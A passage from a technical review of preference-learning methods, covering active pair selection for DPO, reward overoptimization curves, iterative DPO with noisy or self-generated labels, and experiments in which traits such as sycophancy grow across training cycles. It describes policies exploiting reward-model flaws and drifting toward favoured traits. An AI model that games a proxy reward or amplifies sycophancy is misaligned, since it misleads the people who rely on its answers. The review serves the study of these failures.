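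The earlier normal model suggests what such a test might find. Suppose the true rewards and the random errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and we choose the 128 largest gaps among 2,048. The chosen gaps average 2.25, and at that size the policy predicts a 90% preference when the real figure is about 75%. Gaps in random pairs average 0.80, and at that size the policy predicts 69% when the real figure is about 59%. The policy therefore overstates the preference by about 15 points on the chosen pairs and 10 on the random ones. A chosen pair is no more overrated than a random pair with the same gap, because the rule selects on the gap alone. The overstatement is larger in the chosen batch because it contains more of the large gaps, where the policy overstates most.

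One batch of 128 labels would be enough to detect a 15-point error, since the standard error of an agreement rate near 75% is about 4 points at that size. The developer has already paid for these labels, so the only extra expense is a random batch for comparison. The test has to use predictions the policy made before training on the labels.

### Choosing by lack of evidence

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, choose pairs by how little the existing labels reveal about the gap, whatever its size. For each pair they compute how the gap would respond to small changes in the policy's parameters $\theta$:

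$$d = \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_2).$$

They then choose the pair with the largest

$$u = \sqrt{d^\top V^{-1} d},$$

where $V$ adds up $d\,d^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. If 100 earlier pairs differed by one unit in length and a single pair differed by one unit in tone, $u$ is 0.1 for another pair of the first kind and 1 for another of the second. The measure shrinks with the square root of the number of similar comparisons, like the bonus of the optimistic slot-machine player. The reference drops out of $d$ because it doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the rule uses the policy's gradient and ignores how high the implicit reward is.

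This makes the rule less prone to a winner's curse, since it favors poorly known gaps, which may be overestimated or underestimated. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, combine uncertainty with deliberate optimism. In the version they analyze theoretically, the algorithm picks the prompt whose best attainable value is most uncertain, then the response with the highest optimistic estimate.

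Lin and colleagues prove that the error in the gap is at most a constant times $u$, plus a small term. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks and assumes that a bounded true reward generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't cover policies that can't express the true reward, or the transformers used in language models, though Lin and colleagues argue that it should extend to transformers. After many comparisons of long and short answers, the effect of length counts as settled under $V$, even if the policy has learned that effect in a form that fails on unusual answers. The rule will then seldom pick pairs that test the effect of length, so a systematic error can persist.

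In each round, models of 2 to 7 billion parameters wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and each rule chose 50 of them. To save memory, Lin and colleagues computed gradients only for a small set of added weights and compressed them to 8,192 numbers. Training continued from the previous round's policy, without a reset that would weaken the loop. A separate reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final policies' answers to 100 prompts.

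ActiveDPO produced the highest average rewards across the models and the two tasks, summarization and long-form question answering. The largest-gap rule did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that large gaps are often mistakes early on, when the estimate is poor, and mostly correct predictions later, when another label improves the policy little. This explanation fits the average push of $p - \hat p$, which disappears as the predictions become accurate. It is less convincing for the rule's good start on Llama-2, because every gap is still zero when the rule chooses the first batch.

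The same reward model labels the pairs and scores the policy, so a policy that learns the reward model's flaws would get a higher score for them. ActiveDPO's advantage is therefore in learning that model's preferences from few labels. Lin and colleagues did not test whether $u$ is larger for pairs with larger errors, which would have checked the rule directly.

### Searching among consistent answers

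In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) look for both uncertainty and confident mistakes, using a signal other than the implicit reward. For each mathematics or physics problem, the policy writes eight solutions. The method pairs a solution that reaches the most common final answer with one that reaches the least common, and labels the first the winner. The share of solutions that reach an answer estimates the policy's probability of giving it. This score is also self-referential, but unlike the implicit reward, it doesn't depend on the reference model.

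In each round, an outside judge, GPT-5, labels 300 pairs with access to the correct answers. Half are the pairs for which the fewest of the eight solutions share the most common answer. The other half come from problems on which at least four or five solutions agree. Xu and colleagues expected confident mistakes on problems unlike those the policy has solved, so for this half they chose the problems whose internal representations in the model were farthest from those of any problem the judge had confirmed in the previous round. The remaining high-agreement pairs keep the policy's own labels, and the policy also writes and labels new problems.

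The search for confident mistakes worked. In the fourth round with Llama-3-8B, 83% to 87% of the high-agreement pairs chosen by distance were mislabeled, depending on the dataset. The rate was 70% to 74% when the pairs chosen were those with the lowest agreement within the high-agreement group, and substantially less when they were chosen at random. Comparable error rates for the implicit reward are missing, for both chosen and random confident pairs. The outside labels corrected the chosen pairs, but mistakes on the unchosen ones went into training as self-labels.

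Xu and colleagues also found correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between agreement and accuracy on test problems after the fourth round. A high correlation doesn't imply that agreement is calibrated to accuracy. If accuracy were always half the level of agreement, the correlation would be perfect, but answers with 80% agreement would be right only 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues include a baseline that they call the preference certainty rule of Muldrew and colleagues. They describe it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, meaning the smallest gaps, but the original rule chooses the largest. If their code follows their description, the baseline compares the smallest-gap rule with random choice and does not test the original rule. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B after four rounds. The column for outside labels alone comes from a test that removed the self-labels and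 the new problems.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Smallest gaps | CoAct, outside labels alone | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.57 | 37.28 | 36.38 | 43.58 |
| MATH | 12.07 | 11.08 | 11.95 | 14.46 |
| WebInstruct (physics) | 9.62 | 14.53 | 13.53 | 15.97 |

With outside labels alone, CoAct's selection was 1.8 points better than random selection on GSM8K, 3.9 points better on WebInstruct and no better on MATH. The smallest-gap rule gave similar results. The WebInstruct test has only 156 problems, so a difference of 4 or 5 points is 6 to 8 problems. Most of full CoAct's lead over random selection on GSM8K, and all of it on MATH, came from the self-labels and new problems. These enlarged the training set from 300 pairs per round to between 865 and 1,421 for this model.

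Xu and colleagues argue that self-labels help whenever fewer than half of them are wrong. With $N_o$ outside labels and $N_s$ self-labels, of which a share $\epsilon$ are wrong, they calculate an effective number of labels:

$$N_o + N_s(1-2\epsilon)^2.$$

With 300 outside labels and 700 self-labels, where 20% of the self-labels are wrong, the formula gives 552. It assumes that every self-label is equally likely to be wrong. But the distance test found groups of problems on which most confident labels were wrong, and extra self-labels on such problems would repeat the mistake. Even if the assumption holds, 552 is an upper bound, because a noisy label carries at most $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as much information as a clean one.

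### Outside labels for close pairs, self-labels for the rest

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, begin with an algorithm that requests a label only when there is little evidence about a pair. It measures evidence much as ActiveDPO does, but for rewards that are linear in known features. For language models, they replace this measure with the size of the implicit reward gap between the two responses. Their practical method, ADPO, requests an outside label when the gap is below a threshold and otherwise treats the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner. The printed formula reverses these two cases, but the paper's text and the number of labels requested at each threshold show that the version described here is the intended one.

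The replacement changes what uncertainty means. Two equally good responses should have a small gap no matter how many labels the policy has learned from, so the rule keeps requesting labels for such pairs. If a pair has a large gap by chance, the rule treats the policy's preference as certain, even if almost no evidence supports that preference. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees don't apply to ADPO.

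The rule sends the judge the pairs whose reward gaps are most likely to be understated and withholds those whose gaps are most likely to be exaggerated. At a gap of 1.5, the policy predicts an 82% chance that the higher-reward response is preferred. If the two responses are equally good, an outside label would push the gap down by 0.32 on average, whereas ADPO's self-label pushes it up by $1-\hat p = 0.18$.

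Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on about 62,000 labeled pairs, revealing each label only when the rule selected that pair for outside labeling. The policy didn't write the responses, and training passed over the data only once, so an exaggerated gap could affect later pairs only through what the policy had learned from earlier ones. The table gives scores for two of the six benchmarks and the average of all six. The number of self-labels is 62,000 minus the number of outside labels.

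| Method | Outside labels | Self-labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 27.90 | 40.36 | 57.29 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 46,000 | 20.39 | 48.41 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 38,000 | 24.41 | 47.56 | 58.59 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 30,000 | 28.51 | 45.52 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 19,000 | 29.26 | 43.20 | 58.80 |
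| DPO | 62,000 | 0 | 29.72 | 41.88 | 58.66 |

With a threshold of 1.5, ADPO scored higher on average than ordinary DPO while using about half as many outside labels. The whole lead came from TruthfulQA, and ADPO averaged 0.3 points lower than DPO on the other five benchmarks. As the share of self-labels rose, the TruthfulQA score rose and the GSM8K score fell, eventually below its level before training.

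Ji and colleagues also ran the selection rule without self-labels, skipping pairs whose implicit reward gap was above the threshold. With 38,000 to 43,000 outside labels, the average score was between 58.44 and 58.50. Ordinary DPO, which took pairs in the order they came and stopped after 35,700 labels, scored 58.60. Because that order didn't depend on the gaps, this run is the closest comparison with random selection. Choosing pairs with small gaps did not improve on it, so ADPO's gain came from the self-labels.

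The number of outside labels also shows that the self-labels affected the selection. At a threshold of 1.0, the rule requested about 40,000 outside labels when the policy skipped the confident pairs, but only 16,000 when the policy labeled them itself. Training on self-labels pushed many more gaps over the threshold, so the policy sent fewer pairs to the judge. Some widening would be justified if the self-labels were right. Ji and colleagues could have checked them against the hidden labels, but their main results don't include how often the two agreed. The drop in outside labels is still a measurable effect of the feedback loop, in which the policy's confidence reduces the outside evidence that could correct it.

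### Filtering pairs that already have labels

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, shrink a dataset in which every pair already has a label. They subtract the labeled loser's implicit reward from the labeled winner's and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. They compute the rewards with a finished Llama-3 model and its reference model, then train different models on the selected pairs. The models being trained never influence the selection, so there is no self-referential loop.

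They justify the rule on the grounds that pairs with gaps near zero are more uncertain. But they rank pairs by the signed gap, so the pairs where the implicit reward contradicts the label most strongly come first. If the scoring model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, the selected tenth consists entirely of contradictions. Selecting on agreement with the label biases the fitted gap, as described earlier, and here the bias runs against the scoring model. For example, if judges prefer the scoring model's favorite of two responses 80% of the time, a filter that keeps every disagreement and a quarter of the agreements makes the two responses look equally good.

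For each of four datasets, reward models trained on the selected pairs scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on a random tenth of the data. Policies trained with DPO on the selected pairs had length-corrected win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than those trained on random pairs. But on RewardBench's reasoning problems, the reward models trained on selected pairs scored lower than those trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets, by up to 5.7 points.

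Which data are best may depend on the model being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different datasets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Qi and colleagues found that the choice of scoring model mattered much less. With three scoring models, RewardBench scores were between 74.9% and 75.9%. Their explanation is that pairs that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for others. But the three models might also disagree with the same mistaken labels.

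When a label contradicts the scoring model, the label is valuable if the model is wrong but harmful to train on if the label is wrong. Results for SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, suggest that both occur. Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest values gave a RewardBench score of 70.6%, but training on the smallest 5% gave only 62.8%, below the 68.8% from a random 10%. Even 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The strongest contradictions probably include many labeling mistakes. Relabeling a sample of them would show how many, but the filter uses only the existing labels.

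## Measured overoptimization in DPO and in repeated rounds of feedback

A language model can get worse during preference training even when its own estimates are not used to choose the data. Researchers have measured this decline since 2022, first with separate reward models and then with DPO. These results are the baseline for judging any claim that iterative DPO reinforces its own mistakes.

### Gold reward curves

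Because human judgments are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with those of a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

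Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,d^*$. If $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is about 55, and returns to its starting level at about 403. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d$ replaces $\log d$ in the formula. Gao and colleagues chose that form using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

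More labels raised the gold reward and reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same labels instead of one did not raise the gold reward, but using four times as many labels raised it substantially.

The winner's curse explains only part of the curve. Gao and colleagues prove that independent, normally distributed errors slow the rise in gold reward without reversing it, as in the earlier normal model. They connect this steady shortfall with $a$, and attribute the downturn, and so most of $b$, to distribution shift. As the policy moves toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, the reward model's scores predict quality less accurately.

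The formula also predicts the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ with a newly trained reward model, the distances add up, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same. The total gold reward is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

Splitting the distance in the example into four rounds raises the gold reward from 1.48 to 3.53. The whole gain comes from the term with $b$, so in this model, fresh labels reduce the damage from distribution shift but leave the winner's curse unchanged.

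### DPO on a fixed dataset

DPO produces the same hump-shaped curve even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a related method that stops widening the gap between winner and loser once the gap reaches a fixed margin. For each method and model size, they tried seven values of $\beta$, which let the policies move different distances from the reference. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during one pass over the data and again at the end.

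As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Policies with a weak KL constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse from there. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Similar trends appeared with a Gemma-2 model and with a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

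The formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$ sampling, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so this is only weak evidence that DPO and reinforcement learning fail in the same way.

The implicit reward was not a useful warning sign of overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues compared the policy's win rate with how often the implicit reward ranked labeled pairs correctly, and found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. The training loss was just as uninformative. A policy can evidently rank the responses in a dataset well and still assign too much reward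 to the new ones it has learned to write.

Length accounts for part of the error. The researchers regressed the log-ratio between policy and reference on the length of the policy's own responses. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in policies that stayed closer to the reference, which suggests that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. But training the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction didn't remove the hump, so the policy must also have been exploiting other errors.

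### Why a fixed dataset is enough

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can minimize the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives each the same probability. The dataset contains two comparisons between the first and second responses, and each wins once. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two equal probability. A policy that writes each of them 49% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes each 1% of the time and the third response 98% of the time, even though the dataset contains no comparisons involving the third.

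A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the probabilities of the rest depend on how the network generalizes. The researchers showed this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They first trained it to imitate a preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset, while the probability of the two compared sequences fell.

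Distribution shift is therefore the best explanation for the hump. Repeated training on the same noisy labels can't explain a peak within the first pass, and normally distributed errors alone can't cause a downturn. These runs also had no data feedback loop, because all responses and labels were fixed in advance and the implicit reward affected only how strongly each label counted. Distribution shift may also be why an iterative method improves and then declines. Evidence of a data feedback loop would require a comparison that changes only the model's influence on the data.

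Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the KL penalty fails to prevent the shift. Let $\rho$ be the implicit reward gap divided by $\beta$. Near the start of training, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the last term restrains it. If the compared responses come from the current policy, this restraint acts on average in the same direction as the KL penalty. If they come from the reference policy, it mainly limits changes in the probabilities of typical reference responses, and the policy can shift probability to other responses with little restraint.

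In their numerical example with four responses, the reference policy produces the best one 10% of the time. The optimal policy produces it 18% of the time with $\beta=1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta=0.05$. The restraint closely matches the KL penalty at $\beta=1$, but the match deteriorates quickly when $\beta$ is small, and the restraint can even push the policy away from the reference.

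As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues weight each pair of responses by how much more likely the current policy is to write them than the reference was. They limit the weights because, as shown earlier, such ratios vary enormously for long responses. The weighting reduced overoptimization, especially when $\beta$ was small. But it can't provide labels for responses missing from the dataset. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit with image generators in *SIPO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on preferences between images that came from stronger generators and that it could hardly have produced itself. Ordinary training lowered the model's score on a benchmark of human preferences. Weighting prevented the loss but brought no clear improvement.

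In a related explanation, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes overoptimization, especially the simultaneous drop in the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses, to not normalizing the implicit reward over responses that don't appear in training.

Sampling from the current policy should help if this account is right. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO on fixed data with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new responses throughout training. DPO often produced invalid output when $\beta$ was low, while GRPO's output was always valid, even with no KL penalty. The two methods also learn from different signals, so generating new responses may not be the only reason for the difference.

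### Four rounds with fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests the effect of fresh outside labels over several rounds. The experiments used a separate reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, so they don't measure DPO directly. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

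Overoptimization shrank from round to round but didn't disappear. After the first round of labels, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above that level even at high divergence. The reward model's average score also moved closer to the gold reward, though most methods gained little after the third round. For the policies furthest from the start, the two models' score distributions diverged again.

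Pooling the labels from every round worked best, but by the fourth round it provided 4,000 labels, compared with 1,000 from the latest round alone. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new labels but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than using the latest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the number of labels. Gao and colleagues had found that their reward models learned little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, so random error may have mattered here as well as distribution shift. A single round with 4,000 labels on the original model's responses would help separate the two.

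Combining reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, gave no clear advantage over using the latest one alone. With larger reward models (160 million parameters), averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling.

The starting policy had the largest effect on recovery from overoptimization. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and the policy it was trained from improved results steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

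A moving reference can hardly explain this difference. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 would lower the policy's reward by only 0.02. The damage must carry over between rounds mainly through the policy's weights. Wolf and colleagues point to falling entropy, which leaves the policy with fewer alternatives to its bad responses. Even after new labels correct the reward model, the policy can remain unable to use the correction.

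*PILAF* (2025) found a similar problem in online DPO, where outside labels arrive at every training step. The experiment started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With ordinary sampling, the policy's KL divergence from the reference rose quickly while its reward improved less and less. With PILAF's method of sampling responses for comparison, the policy eventually reached a higher reward at a much lower divergence. The policy's starting point and the choice of responses can therefore matter even when every label is new.

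### Iterative DPO with mislabeled pairs

Iterative DPO usually outperforms DPO on fixed data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) identifies the separate preference model that labels new pairs as a key reason. *TPMM-DPO* shows what happens when some preference labels are wrong. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on 12,000 prompts. In each round, the latest policy generated responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labeled them, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs.

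They compared two choices of reference for the next round. Standard iterative DPO uses the latest policy. Their alternative merges all the policies so far, by taking a weighted average of the models' parameters:

$$\theta^*=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad \alpha_t\ge 0,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1.$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are learned from preference data, with an added term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy. The table gives win rates in percent against the model before preference training, judged by GPT-4.1-nano. Both methods have the same first round.

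| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2, latest policy as reference | Round 3, latest policy as reference | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

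With no swapped labels, standard iterative DPO improved in every round, so a moving reference alone didn't lower quality within three rounds. With 10% of labels swapped, its win rate peaked in the second round and then fell by 1.8 points. That drop is small for a test with 1,000 prompts, where the standard error of a win rate is about 1.5 points. But on prompts from a different dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and the average score from the 13-billion-parameter reward model also fell.

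Random swaps should not reverse what DPO learns from a large enough dataset. If the better response still wins 90% of the time, the labels imply a positive reward gap of $\log 9$, or 2.2. The decline more likely comes from fitting individual wrong labels, about 1,200 per round. With a moving reference, those mistakes carry over into the next round. Label noise and the moving reference together explain the result better than the winner's curse, because the labels weren't chosen using the policy's own estimate.

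The accumulated loss is easiest to see with 70% of labels swapped. Most labels then favor the worse response, and the win rate of standard iterative DPO fell in every round. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information about quality, and the win rate hardly changed. Repeating the experiment with the original model as a fixed reference would show how much of the accumulated loss depends on updating the reference between rounds.

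In the third round, merging improved the win rate by 6.9 points with no swapped labels, 8.7 points with 10% swapped and 5.7 points with 30%. Most of the advantage appeared even with clean labels, so merging does more than limit the effects of noise. A merged reference keeps some of the earlier policies, so it should move more slowly than the latest policy. Chen and colleagues found in theory that following the latest policy only partway limits how much the model concentrates on a few responses, which might explain part of the benefit.

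The results also depended on how evenly the weights were spread across the policies. With 10% of labels swapped, a simple average of the policies reached 63.7% in the third round. Learned weights reached only 63.0% without the extra term that keeps them from concentrating on one policy, but 68.4% with the best setting of that term.

*TPMM-DPO* also reports that the reward gap oscillates strongly during standard training with 30% of labels swapped. This differs from the oscillation in Chen and colleagues' theory, where preferences must be cyclic. A single reward model ranks responses in a consistent order, and randomly swapping fewer than half the labels leaves the majority preference for each pair unchanged.

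### Other measurements round by round

Several other projects report an early peak in different settings. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used iterative DPO to train a model that reconstructs a text from another language model's internal activations, with up to six rounds that each started from the previous policy. Reconstructions improved greatly in the first few rounds and more slowly afterward, while repetition within each output kept growing. Outputs for different inputs remained distinct, so the model hadn't collapsed onto one generic answer. A preference signal that doesn't penalize repetition enough is a more plausible cause than random error, which would be unlikely to favor repetition round after round.

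*ImProver 2* (2026) applied a related method to models that rewrite formal proofs. A measure based on a proof's dependencies peaked in the second round, and measures of length and modularity peaked in the third. Later rounds brought no further progress or made the results worse. The researchers interpret this as saturation, in which the model has learned the most common improvements and the remaining examples are narrower or noisier. This would be a distribution shift in the training data caused by the model's own progress, which can happen without the model overrating anything.

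*BideDPO* (2025) trained an image generator to follow both a text prompt and a further condition on the image. Performance improved for three rounds and fell slightly in the fourth. The researchers suspect that the generator had begun to fit consistent errors in the model that scored its images. They also suggest that the preferred and dispreferred images had become harder to tell apart, which would make the labels less informative. They didn't test these explanations separately.

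*POET* (2025) trained language models to rewrite prompts for image generators. Results improved for six rounds, after which image quality and aesthetics declined while the match between image and text kept improving. Each round used 10,000 of about 60,000 training examples, so the decline began when examples started to repeat. Reuse could preserve the random errors of earlier rounds, much as it did in the prompt-editing loops of Hu and Tang. But random error doesn't obviously explain why one quality improved while others declined. The labels may instead have given too much weight to matching the text.

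A control experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of updating the reference. It compares the full method, which improves the responses in the dataset between rounds, with a version that keeps the data fixed and updates only the reference. The fixed-data version had lower win rates on prompts from outside the training distribution, but the comparison doesn't show whether updating the reference helped or hurt relative to leaving it unchanged.

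A policy can also drift in style while its overall score improves. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through four rounds of iterative DPO. Each round used 5,000 new prompts and labels from PairRM, the outside ranking model that SELM also used. They used GPT-4o to infer which response features, such as clarity, tone or depth of knowledge, accounted for the preferences. The distribution of these features moved progressively further from the initial DPO model's.

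As in the earlier two-response example, a slight but constant preference is enough to cause this drift, even when the labels contain no errors. The drift most likely builds up because each round starts from the previous round's policy and the judge's preferences stay the same. Kim and colleagues counteract it by assigning each prompt a set of features, preserving the features' original distribution, and describing those features in the model's instructions. Their method raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 7.66 points over the model before preference training, 2.11 points more than iterative DPO did. The two methods also differed in their labels, since Kim and colleagues used self-labels and iterative DPO used PairRM.

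### When the newer model always wins

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a behavioral trait grows when a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, a mystical tone ("bliss") and a superstitious optimism ("lucky"). GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

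In most experiments, each model learned by imitating its predecessor's answers or documents, and each cycle restarted from the original model. Traits usually persisted or faded. They grew in only 12 of 270 runs with documents. For answers, the researchers selected cases where a trait had grown and repeated them with new random seeds. The growth recurred in 25% of runs that kept the first trained model, and in fewer than 1% of runs that retrained it. These results look more like chance variation than a reliable feedback loop.

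DPO produced a different result when each cycle started from the previous cycle's policy and used it as the reference. Each pair used that policy's response as the preferred one and the original model's as the dispreferred one, without a judge. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, "lucky" and "bliss" grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly changed. Every run with 80, 120 or 160 pairs per cycle amplified "lucky". Comparing the latest policy with the one two cycles back, instead of with the original model, also amplified the trait.

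When each DPO cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly stayed at the same level or faded. The exception was a setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, but the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Continuing from the previous model was not enough by itself, since document training done this way on the same Qwen model produced no significant amplification. Traits grew reliably only with both continued training and a preference for the newer outputs.

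The labels in this experiment have a precise meaning. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $\pi_{t-1}$ the latest policy. If a pair contains responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that $y_1$ was the one from the latest policy, and so the winner, is

$$\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)+\pi_{t-1}(y_2)\,\pi_0(y_1)}
=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right).$$

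This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $\log(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_0)$, which is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$. Always preferring the newer model therefore amounts to labeling with a magnified version of its implicit reward, even though nobody computes that reward.

With unlimited data and exact training, restarting would not prevent amplification. The optimal policy in the next cycle would be

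$$\pi_t\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose earlier training has doubled the odds of a trait-filled response against a plain one. With $\beta=0.1$, exact training would raise those odds to 1,024 times their original value after a restart, or 2,048 times if training continued from the latest policy. Actual training on a hundred or so pairs stops far short of either, so a restart discards each cycle's limited progress, while continued training accumulates it. This would also explain why a restarted model could amplify a trait when trained on more data at a constant learning rate. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of consecutive DPO cycles, but this limit may offer less protection as each cycle gets longer.

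The labels favor the latest change in every cycle, and continued training accumulates it in both the policy and the reference. This is enough to explain the growth without random selection or distribution shift. The answers remained fairly coherent in most runs, although their sentences became much shorter. Coherence fell sharply in three runs with low $\beta$ and larger datasets. An outside judge who stopped preferring the trait once it became excessive could have reversed the trend, but the experiment instead used a rule that always favored the newer model.

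## Experiments where the policy's own reward supplies the labels

Roe and colleagues' labels favored the latest policy without anyone computing an implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues compute the implicit reward and label new pairs with it, so there is no outside judgment of those pairs to correct a mistake. Experiments with other self-labeling methods involve the same kind of feedback loop, but the score comes from the policy's reply to a grading prompt or the share of its answers that agree.

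### Bootstrapping with the implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues start from two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, one based on Zephyr-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B. In each round, the latest policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the winner and loser. The policy trains on 9,600 of these pairs and then becomes the next reference. As calculated earlier, noise alone can make the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses look clearly different.

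The raw implicit reward had a strong bias toward length. In the first round, the winners it picked were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The researchers therefore subtracted a length penalty, sized so that winners and losers had almost the same average length. In a test on Zephyr with self-labels alone, one round without the penalty raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 only from 12.69% to 13.32%. With the penalty it reached 18.88%, and with twice the penalty only 14.40%. Nearly the whole gain thus depended on a correction that the developers supplied because they knew length is a poor substitute for quality.

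Original preference pairs, the other safeguard, make up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama. Adding them to the self-labels raised the best score from 18.88% to 20.71% for Zephyr and from 26.93% to 27.55% for Llama.

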